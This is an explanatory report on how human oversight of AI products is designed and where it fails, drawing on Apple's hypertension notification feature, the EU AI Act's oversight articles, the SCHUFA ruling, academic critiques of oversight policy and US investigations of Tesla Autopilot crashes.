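# Human oversight of AI products built for documented scenarios: how it is designed and where it fails

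## What a documented scenario is and where people oversee it

Human oversight of an AI product means that people are responsible for watching what the product does and for changing or stopping it when it goes wrong. Companies assign people to this job in cars, hospitals, schools and offices, partly because regulators ask for it and partly because no developer can test a product in every situation where it will be used. A *documented scenario* is a company's written record of the uses, users and conditions for which it designed, tested and released its product. Oversight gets difficult when the product is used in situations that the record doesn't cover.

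### A blood pressure warning on a watch

The Apple Watch feature that warns of possible hypertension (high blood pressure) is a convenient example because much of its paperwork is public. An optical sensor in the watch detects changes in blood volume under the skin, and a machine-learning model scores each usable signal for the risk of hypertension. Software on the phone combines the scores over 30 days, and the wearer gets a notification if the pattern suggests hypertension. The feature does not measure blood pressure or give a reading, according to Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025).

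Apple wrote the documented scenario for its hypertension notification feature, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) attached it to the letter that cleared the feature for sale in September 2025. The feature is for adults aged 22 and over who have never been diagnosed with hypertension, and they don't need a prescription. It is not intended for use during pregnancy, or for replacing a normal diagnosis, checking whether a treatment is working or keeping track of blood pressure. Apple also warns in the document that people who get no notification may still have hypertension.

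Those few sentences determined how the feature was tested. PMDA, the Japanese regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes a trial with 2,229 people in the United States who represented the intended users and had never been diagnosed with hypertension. They wore the watch for 30 days and measured their own blood pressure with a cuff, twice each morning and twice each night. The feature notified 41.2% of those who had hypertension and correctly did not notify 92.3% of those who did not. Among 100 such wearers, about 31 would have hypertension (the share behind Apple's figures). Roughly 13 of the 31 would get a notification and 18 would not, while about 5 wearers without hypertension would get one by mistake. These errors are frequent, but Apple measured and published them, so they are part of the documented scenario. The trial provides no comparable figures for pregnant wearers.

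The clearance depends on the same text. To get it, Apple had to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For the comparison, Apple chose a program that checks hospital heart traces for a heart muscle disease, and argued that both products have the same intended use because each flags one condition for follow-up. Clinicians use that program, whereas anyone can use the watch, so the argument depended heavily on how broadly Apple described the use. The FDA requires a new filing if Apple makes a major change to the intended use, but Apple may make changes that fit a plan the agency has already reviewed.

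Apple (2025) asks anyone who gets a notification to log their blood pressure with a cuff for seven days and show the results to a health provider at their next visit. The provider can therefore check the cases the product flags, but never sees those in which no notification appeared.

Companies also write such documents with liability in mind. The watch papers have little on this, but in its manual for a robotic lawnmower, Honda tells owners that the operator or user is responsible for accidents to other people or their property. A court may disagree. Mowers also show how little a written limit does by itself. Some manuals warn that hedgehogs are active at night but leave the schedule to the owner. Some Husqvarna models have a setting that parks the mower from sunset to sunrise, so owners who turn it on don't have to remember the warning.

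Other fields have their own names for the same kind of document. Engineers of automated vehicles use the term *operational design domain* for the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they designed the vehicle to drive. EU law uses *intended purpose* for the use that a provider declares for an AI system in its documents and marketing, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act bases its duty of human oversight on that purpose.

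### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight usually sort people's roles by how often the person acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, a person on the loop, who watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall results. Choosing among these roles mostly means trading control against speed. Approving each decision gives the most control but takes the longest, and under heavy volume people start approving decisions without checking them. Watching is quicker but depends on attention, which fades. Reviewing overall results works at almost any volume but finds harm to individuals late.

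Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think this ordering hides a difference in kind. They point to a well-known scale of automation levels from 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. This is only one step on the scale, but Baum and Laux see a break, because the computer no longer needs the person's approval to act and the person can only stop it.

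Their definitions depend on the person's causal role. In a *human-in-the-loop* design, an output takes effect only after a person has contributed to it or approved it. In a *human-on-the-loop* design, the product acts by default, and a person can intervene from outside to correct it. If that person falls asleep, a human-in-the-loop product releases nothing, while a human-on-the-loop product releases everything.

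Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop does not depend on how often they act. Someone who signs off one decision a month is in the loop if the decision cannot take effect without the signature, and someone who corrects a machine forty times an hour is on the loop if it would otherwise carry on. Being in the loop guarantees very little, because a signature given carelessly still lets the decision take effect. Requiring one protects against an overseer who is asleep, but not against one who clicks "approve" without reading. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approver in it. That seems logically right, though they offer a taxonomy and no measurements.

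The answer also depends on the decision in question. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The same driver is in the loop for the lane change and on the loop for the route, but has no control over the emergency braking, except perhaps by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. Oversight of the watch also varies by decision. Nobody reviews the model's output before the notification goes out, but a doctor has to make any diagnosis.

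A person on the loop can set limits in advance, correct a product while it runs or review its work later, but later review cannot undo what the product has already done. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they read anonymised chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The team used that feedback to update the assistant only once, and the update did not correct bad answers students had already received. The tutors found the work repetitive and stayed unsure whether their corrections made any difference.

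An *overseer* is a person assigned to monitor an AI product and able to change or stop what it does. The assignment is part of the definition. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that patients who use a mental health chatbot do not count as its oversight personnel, and the same goes for someone wearing a watch. Baum and Laux are stricter and reserve the term for people on the loop who have real preparation for the job. Ordinary usage also includes a doctor who must approve each output, if she has the power to refuse.

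### What the overseer is supposed to achieve

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) measures oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper describes three ways to achieve this, from easiest to hardest.

*Handover* means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and the person needs to understand the situation at that moment. *Error detection* means finding inadequate outputs and deciding whether to override them. The system may show no sign of trouble, so detection depends on whether the overseer has the knowledge and tools to see the error. *Synergy* means that the person and the system perform better together than either would alone.

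Synergy is hard to achieve because overseers also make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets 95 cases in 100 right. A reviewer catches three of the five errors but also overturns four correct outputs. The pair now gets only 94 right, even though the work looks useful to the reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its September 2025 paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025*, calls the belief that people and machines work better together misleading unless someone has designed the combination with care.

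One overseer does not have to pursue all three aims. Gaube and colleagues separate people who oversee a system in real time from those who work more slowly, looking for patterns across many cases and redesigning or retraining the system, and from compliance staff who enforce rules and contracts. A radiologist who corrects a report can also report the error to the people who can fix the system.

### Inputs nobody planned for

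An *unanticipated input* is a situation the designers did not foresee, whether it falls outside the documented scenario or nominally within it. It helps to separate three kinds, because a defence against one may be useless against the others.

A product may be used under a condition that its documents exclude, as when a pregnant woman leaves the blood pressure feature switched on. The designers foresaw the condition but may not have foreseen that the product would run in it anyway. A question at set-up, a sensor or a software lock can sometimes catch such cases because the condition is already documented.

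In other cases, the documents cover every element but not an unforeseen combination of them. The EDPS gives the example of a system that decides who is eligible for welfare benefits, where an applicant's income records conflict with the income she declared. Records and declarations are both routine, and the system has fields for each. A list of exclusions will not stop this case, because nobody thought to include it.

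Many ordinary cases can also arrive at once. Apple expects its feature to notify more than a million people in its first year. The feature needs 30 days of data, so people who switched it on in the same week would get their first notifications at around the same time, a month later. A clinic could then run out of appointments even though every user and every result matched Apple's description. The documents cover one patient at a time, so checking each input against them would find nothing wrong. The remedy is spare capacity or a way to make the cases wait safely.

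One assumption often used in place of a plan is that automated systems will operate within specific, predetermined conditions. The EDPS considers this assumption flawed. It accepts that designers have to assume something about the environment, since a carmaker does not build every car for the Arctic. But a self-driving car may depend on road markings that wear away and signs that go missing. The EDPS wants safeguards in the system itself that keep it from operating beyond its intended function, because it is not enough for the operator to know the system's limits.

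The other assumption is that a system will transfer control to a person when it meets an atypical case. But a system often cannot reliably assess the limits of its own competence. Even when it registers high uncertainty, it won't alert a person unless somebody has built a mechanism for doing so. The EDPS cites Babylon Health's symptom checker, which patients of a British National Health Service practice used for advice. According to the EDPS, a regulator's report in 2018 and a BBC investigation in 2020 found that the checker missed signs of serious illness, which meant that it gave an answer to patients who needed a doctor.

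The EDPS paper argues from chosen examples of failure, so it can't be used to estimate how often the assumptions fail. The examples do establish that a designer has to justify the assumptions. The second assumption presupposes *escalation*, in which the product, or a monitor attached to it, passes a case to a person.

### Four steps to a rescue

Escalation by itself rescues nobody. Someone or something has to notice the problem, a person has to receive the case in time, the person has to judge it correctly, and the intervention has to take effect. Give each step a 90% chance of success:

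0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561

If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, an invented figure, people rescue about 66% of the cases that need rescuing. The rates can be multiplied without assuming that the steps are independent, because each is conditional on the step before it. The 90% for judgement, for example, covers only cases that have reached a person in time. To rescue 90% of cases overall, each step would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time. If only half the cases reach a person in time, half go unrescued even if every other step works perfectly. A rush of ordinary cases can cause this delay even in a team that copes well on a normal day.

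The sum applies to a product that calls a person in when it needs help. Under continuous supervision no such call comes, so the person must also notice the problem. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge thought this was nearly impossible. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, drew on experiments in which even highly motivated people could not, after about half an hour, keep their attention on a display where little happened. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect problems instead. But someone must then notice when the alarm fails, and too many alarms at once confuse the operator.

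A person who takes over needs time to understand the situation as well as a fast connection. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly has to act on minimal information. If nobody can take over, the outcome depends on the *fallback*, which is what the product does when it cannot continue and no person has stepped in. An automated vehicle's fallback should bring it to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state. Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but noted that an aircraft cannot shut down in flight. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should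 not build the plant.

Human judgement is prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. The EDPS links this bias to trust in the system's apparent expertise, particularly when the person feels unqualified to disagree. Experiments with radiologists have measured the effect. The bias is especially harmful at a gate, where accepting an output only because the machine produced it makes the decision automated again. Success rates from routine cases can hide this problem, because agreeing with the machine is usually correct.

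Even a correct judgement may have no effect. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the formal authority to change a category, but according to the EDPS, they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Gaube and colleagues would count this as a failure of capability, which in their framework includes permission and willingness to act as well as skill.

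Bainbridge saw a common cause behind several of these weaknesses. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hard part. The operator also loses daily practice, so her physical skills fade and her knowledge of the process becomes harder to recall. When she does have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual despite being out of practice.

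*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later paper on Bainbridge's argument, warns against concluding that the human is the defective component. It treats people's variability as an asset that most of the field's usual safety measures depend on. Bainbridge made a similar point when she noted that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, and that plants train operators to follow instructions but rely on them to fill the gaps. She proposed modest remedies: some hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, a simulator. Because trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, she wanted them to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She expected the most successful systems, where operators hardly ever get to intervene, to need the most investment in training.

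## EU law: human oversight tied to a declared purpose

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, declares what the system is for, and most of the other duties refer to that declaration. The rules that matter most for oversight are in Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26.

The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads English CVs for office jobs, scores each from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then chooses whom to interview. The employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

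### From the sales brochure to the recruiter

The software company cannot narrow the intended purpose just by writing a cautious manual, because the AI Act's definition also covers the company's sales materials and statements (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). If a brochure recommends the tool for hiring nurses, nursing jobs are probably part of the purpose, and the company has to assess the risks there too.

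That assessment falls under Article 9. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use, estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, and evaluate any others that appear in data collected after launch. One obvious risk is that the screening tool marks down career breaks, which disadvantages women who took parental leave. The provider should first try to remove the problem through design, then add controls for what it can't remove, and give employers information and, where appropriate, training. Before the sale, it has to test the tool against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and it must judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18, which matters if employers use it to select apprentices.

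Much of this goes into the instructions for use. Under Article 13, they must state the purpose, the accuracy to expect and the known or foreseeable circumstances that may reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also describe the input data and the system's performance for particular groups. The screening tool's instructions might warn that accuracy falls for two-column CVs or for degrees from outside Europe. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures, so the employer knows how the company expects a person to supervise the ranking.

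Article 14 allows the provider to build those measures into the product, leave them to the deployer, or do both. The company could prevent the software from sending a rejection by itself. Or it could write in the manual that a recruiter should read some low-ranked CVs, but an employer could skip that step in a busy week. The Act's preamble leans towards built-in measures, as Recital 73 calls, where appropriate, for operational constraints that the system cannot override.

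Article 26 sets out the employer's own duties. The employer must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data suit the intended purpose, so it shouldn't use this tool on Polish CVs. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But it remains free to organise its own staff, and the Act sets no minimum number of recruiters or minutes per CV.

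### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the provider must make possible for overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't prescribe screens or staffing levels, so the details below are one interpretation of what each ability would require.

Under item (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A recruiter who sees only the top 40 names can't do this, because the applicants the tool ranked unfairly low are further down the list. The interface would have to flag CVs that the software failed to read properly and show a sample of low-ranked ones. Someone, probably an analyst, would also have to check totals across many vacancies, since a fall in the share of women on shortlists can't be seen from any single CV.

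Sampling takes less time than reading every application, but it protects individual applicants less. If a vacancy attracts 400 applications and a recruiter needs three minutes for each, reading them all takes 20 hours, which is the work the employer bought the tool to avoid. If she reads the 40 on the shortlist and a tenth of the other 360, the sample of 36 adds less than two hours. But if the tool ranked 18 of those 360 too low, she would find about two of them on average, and the other 16 would stay rejected. Over many vacancies, such samples could reveal a pattern of errors, which the company could then correct.

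Item (b) requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. A recruiter may know about the bias and still follow the score. The interface could hide the score until she has recorded her own view, and the employer could plant CVs with known errors to see whether she notices. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux, co-author of the taxonomy in the previous section, and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that product design and working conditions also cause the bias, and that a duty on providers to enable awareness does not adequately address either.

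Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly (item c). A score of 72 could mean that an applicant ranks above 72% of the others, or that the model estimates she has a 72% chance of an interview. The recruiter needs to know which meaning applies and what the model learned to predict. If the company trained it on past hiring decisions, a high score means the applicant resembles people employers used to hire, who may not have been the best workers. A label next to the score can explain this, but recruiters will need some training to understand what it implies.

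Item (d) is the power not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal is the hardest of these for the software to support. If the tool emails rejections overnight, a recruiter who finds a mistake a week later may be writing to someone who has accepted another job, so the tool should hold rejections for a while before sending them. Overriding an output should take no more effort than accepting it. The employer also has to mean it when it gives recruiters this authority, unlike some managers in Poland's employment services.

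The last ability, item (e), is to intervene or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. It isn't obvious what a safe state is for software that ranks CVs. If the ranking stops but the deadline doesn't change, applicants whose CVs nobody has read lose their chance. A reasonable fallback would keep every application open and extend the deadline. The employer would then need staff who can read the backlog, which would take 20 hours per vacancy.

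These rules do not impose a general requirement for a human-in-the-loop design. Article 14 seems to permit a tool that rejects low-scoring applicants by default while a recruiter watches and restores some of them, as long as the oversight is commensurate with the risk.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act requires human approval before action for one group of products, remote biometric identification systems. These identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to Recital 73, the two may come from different organisations, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the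 system to log both checks automatically.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends mostly on the two people checking the match "separately". If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer just follows the first, the rate stays at one in ten. Full independence is unlikely even with careful reviewers, because they're looking at the same two similar faces. A log entry can show that two people confirmed the match, but not that they judged it independently. The draft European standard on oversight, which the German standards body DIN published as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists clauses on reviewer independence and on technical means to block unreviewed identifications.

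The two-person check applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the check where a mistake does the most harm. Other protections remain. For example, Article 26 bars law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, though review by one careful officer might satisfy that rule.

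### Uses and inputs that nobody foresaw

Article 14 directs oversight at the risks of using a system for its intended purpose or under conditions of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use contrary to the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. An employer who runs warehouse applications through the office tool is misusing it, and the company should have expected this.

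These limits apply to how a tool is used, and an unusual input does not make the use improper. For example, an applicant might list four years of caring for a parent as a job, with dates and duties, and the tool might mark the entry as a fake employer. Nobody at the provider thought of such a CV, but the recruiter is using the tool as intended. Article 14 therefore covers the case, and item (a) mentions unexpected performance. Article 9 is narrower. It requires measures only against known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The recruiter may therefore have to catch a problem that the provider had no duty to prepare her for.

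The Act gives less protection when a use is neither intended nor reasonably foreseeable. For example, a housing association might choose tenants by running their CVs through the tool. If a court agreed that the company could not reasonably have foreseen this, Article 14 would not have required any oversight measures for it. The housing association would still breach Article 26 by ignoring the instructions.

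Under Article 25, a deployer who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider and takes on legal responsibility for it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft's terms forbid customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but an employee screens CVs with it anyway. The article raises the question of whether one employee's misuse could make the whole company a provider, and a lawyer quoted there thinks companies might take on the role without realising it. A company that doesn't know it is a provider won't carry out a risk assessment or appoint an overseer.

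The monitoring duties in Article 26 help only partly, because deployers monitor the system on the basis of the same instructions. They must suspend its use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, when they have reason to think use *in accordance with the instructions* may present a risk. The housing association's use doesn't fit that wording.

The duty to report serious incidents is broader because the definition of a serious incident does not mention the intended purpose. The definition includes serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants could qualify. A deployer that identifies an incident must tell the provider immediately. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, the provider must then notify the authorities at once and within 15 days at most,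 or two days in certain urgent cases. Article 73 gives the authority seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this reporting as an early warning system. That is accurate for later applicants, because the provider adds what it learns to its risk assessment, and an unforeseen problem becomes a known one. By then, the person the tool wrongly rejected has probably lost the job. The employer may also never identify the incident, since discrimination is rarely visible in a single rejected CV.

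### When the score itself is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a separate EU law that already applies, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It permits them only where they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces.

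The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

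The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had indicated that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. The lender usually cannot explain how the agency calculated the score, and if the agency had made no decision, it would not owe the applicant the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions.

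The same reasoning could apply to the screening tool. If recruiters almost always follow the ranking, a court might treat the score as the decision even though a recruiter approved every rejection. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and recruiters would also be expected to agree almost always with a very accurate tool. Still, an employer whose recruiters could overrule the tool but never did would have trouble showing that the recruiters made the decisions.

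### Whether people can do what the rules ask

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies on how public bodies use algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can supervise an algorithm's decisions, but Green argues that the evidence is against this. If he is right, the policies are both ineffective and harmful, because they make faulty tools look safe for agencies to adopt and shift blame for failures from the agency and the vendor to the official who was supposed to catch them.

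In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, people recruited online made predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score did better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. Green also cites Alex Albright's research on Kentucky, where a risk tool recommended release without money bail for many defendants. Judges overrode that recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk. Explanations of an algorithm's output, a popular remedy, often failed to help people spot bad advice and sometimes made them trust it more.

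This evidence is strongest for routine predictions, where people adjust a score that is already fairly good, and weaker for gross failures. A recruiter has to open a two-column CV to see that the software has turned it into nonsense, but she doesn't need statistical skill.

Green would replace such rules with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then get to review both the justification and the evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

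Laux also wants to rely more on institutions, but he is more hopeful about the people in them. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies handle the same problem in officials with rules that don't depend on trust, such as limited terms, collective decisions, a duty to give reasons and outside review. An employer could borrow these by rotating the recruiters who check rejections, having two of them read doubtful cases, and asking an auditor to review their decisions. All of this takes staff time. Because Laux's argument is about design principles, it doesn't establish how many more errors such a team would catch.

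Other defenders of oversight have tried to define when it works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that an overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. According to the paper, items (d) and (e) of Article 14(4) cover the power to intervene, and the staffing duty in Article 26 covers both power and knowledge. The paper also suggests that automation bias may interfere with an overseer's intentions.

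*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes ways to check compliance that range from checklists to empirical tests. An auditor using a checklist would pass the screening tool if it has a stop button and a training manual. In an empirical test, researchers check whether oversight is effective in its actual setting, for example by giving recruiters a batch of CVs with planted errors and counting how many they catch. This takes considerable expertise in user studies. A checklist takes less work, but it could easily pass the kind of nominal oversight that Green criticizes.

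Testing would answer much of Green's objection, because he would accept human oversight supported by evidence. But the tools might do badly in testing. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, told Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that there is little research on how to improve judges' use of AI advice. Under the Act, providers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance before the sale, without an outside body, even though they have an interest in the result, but Green wants the case for a tool to face public review.

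### A draft standard and later deadlines

The level of testing will depend a good deal on the harmonised standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The table of contents of the DIN draft lists testing for automation bias, which goes further than the awareness in item (b). It also lists reaction times, overload, situations where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and limits on residual risk where the provider leaves measures to the deployer.

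In early October 2026 the oversight standard is still a draft. DIN published it on 7 August and set 7 October as the end of the German public enquiry. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC already adopted a quality management standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The oversight standard may not need a final formal vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the standards bodies allowed key drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry.

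The duties in Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 don't apply yet either. They were due to apply to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other stand-alone uses in Annex III, the National Law Review reported. For AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

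The Commission originally proposed to start the high-risk rules when standards and guidance were available. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, explains that legislators chose fixed dates instead, so a late standard will not postpone the duties again. Under a grace period in Article 111, a system sold before the deadline comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. A company that starts selling its screening tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 as long as it does not significantly change the design.

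## Driver assistance: limits in the manual and a driver who must watch

Like providers under Article 14, carmakers can build the limits of driver assistance into the product or rely on the user to stay within them. Tesla relied on the driver for some of the most important limits, and US agencies have investigated the resulting crashes for ten years.

Tesla's Autopilot holds the speed the driver has set, slows the car behind other vehicles, and keeps it in its lane with a function called Autosteer. Its more capable successor, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also follows a route, changes lanes and turns at junctions. Both systems steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes this as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. The driver is therefore on the loop, and often has to spot a problem without an alert.

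### Limits on paper and limits in software

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate carmakers, separates hard constraints from soft ones. Software imposes a hard constraint automatically. A soft constraint is a caution on the screen or in the manual, and the driver can ignore it. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes both kinds in a 2015 Model S:

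| Condition for using Autopilot | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Seat belt fastened | Blocked activation without it |
| Visible lane markings | Made Autosteer unavailable without them |
| Hands on the wheel at all times | Above 45 mph, warned after one to five minutes without hands; at lower speeds, warned only on some curves |
| Highways and limited-access roads only | Did not restrict use by type of road |

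Limited-access roads have entry and exit ramps, so no traffic crosses them. This mattered because Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect vehicles crossing its path. The software already used GPS and map data to classify roads, so it could have enforced the manual's restriction to limited-access roads. But its categories didn't match the manual's. It treated a divided road with ordinary intersections as "preferred" and let drivers set a speed of up to 90 mph there.

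The manual was also unclear. Christopher Hart, a board member, pointed out that the road in the crash described below was arguably a highway, so a driver could have read the warning and still thought he was following it. Hart also doubted that many owners read the manual.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving a Model S east on US-27A near Williston, Florida. The road has four lanes, a grassy median and intersections without traffic lights. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which tore off the roof and killed him.

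Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, and the longest stretch without detected hands was nearly six minutes. It displayed seven visual warnings and sounded a chime after six of them. Each time, he touched the wheel soon enough to stop the warning sequence. His last input was to set the speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the crash.

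The board calculated that he could have seen the truck for up to 10.4 seconds. The weather was clear, and investigators found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or drugs. But neither he nor the car braked or steered to avoid it. The car's data contained no indication that the system had detected the truck, so it gave no collision warning.

The board named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation as the probable causes. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed, because it let the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. In section 1's terms, the road was an excluded condition that the designers had foreseen, and they relied on the driver not to use Autopilot there.

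The board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find a better way to sense whether a driver is engaged, since someone can touch the wheel without looking at the road. KQED reported that Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, thought GPS mapping could support such restrictions. Tesla replied that Autopilot improved safety overall.

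In September 2016, during the investigation, Tesla shortened the warning times. Above 45 mph, the first alert came after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three minutes if the car was following another vehicle. At 74 mph, a car covers about 4 kilometres in two minutes. A driver who ignored three alerts lost Autosteer for an hour or until restarting the car. A UN rule for lane-keeping systems, which the board expected to take effect in 2018, required a warning after 15 seconds.

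Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and lost its roof, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. By 2021, the other five carmakers had told the NTSB how they would respond to its recommendations, but Tesla had not officially answered, as Transport Topics reported in *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

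### The 2023 recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can require recalls, had also investigated the Williston crash. It closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reasoned that the car's emergency braking system had performed as designed, because such systems were then built to prevent rear-end collisions and no manufacturer it asked had designed one to brake for crossing traffic. This reasoning does not settle whether Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot on such a road.

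In August 2021, the agency opened a new investigation because of 11 crashes at emergency scenes. Data from 2022 cast doubt on whether the steering wheel sensor could ensure that drivers were paying attention. Emergency vehicles were visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes, the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of those 11 cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the crash, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*.

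NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (NHTSA, 2024) sets aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash, or the evidence was unclear. The rest included 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

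Investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those. In a separate count of 135 incidents, 82% of the drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so the checks did not reliably measure whether a driver was watching the road.

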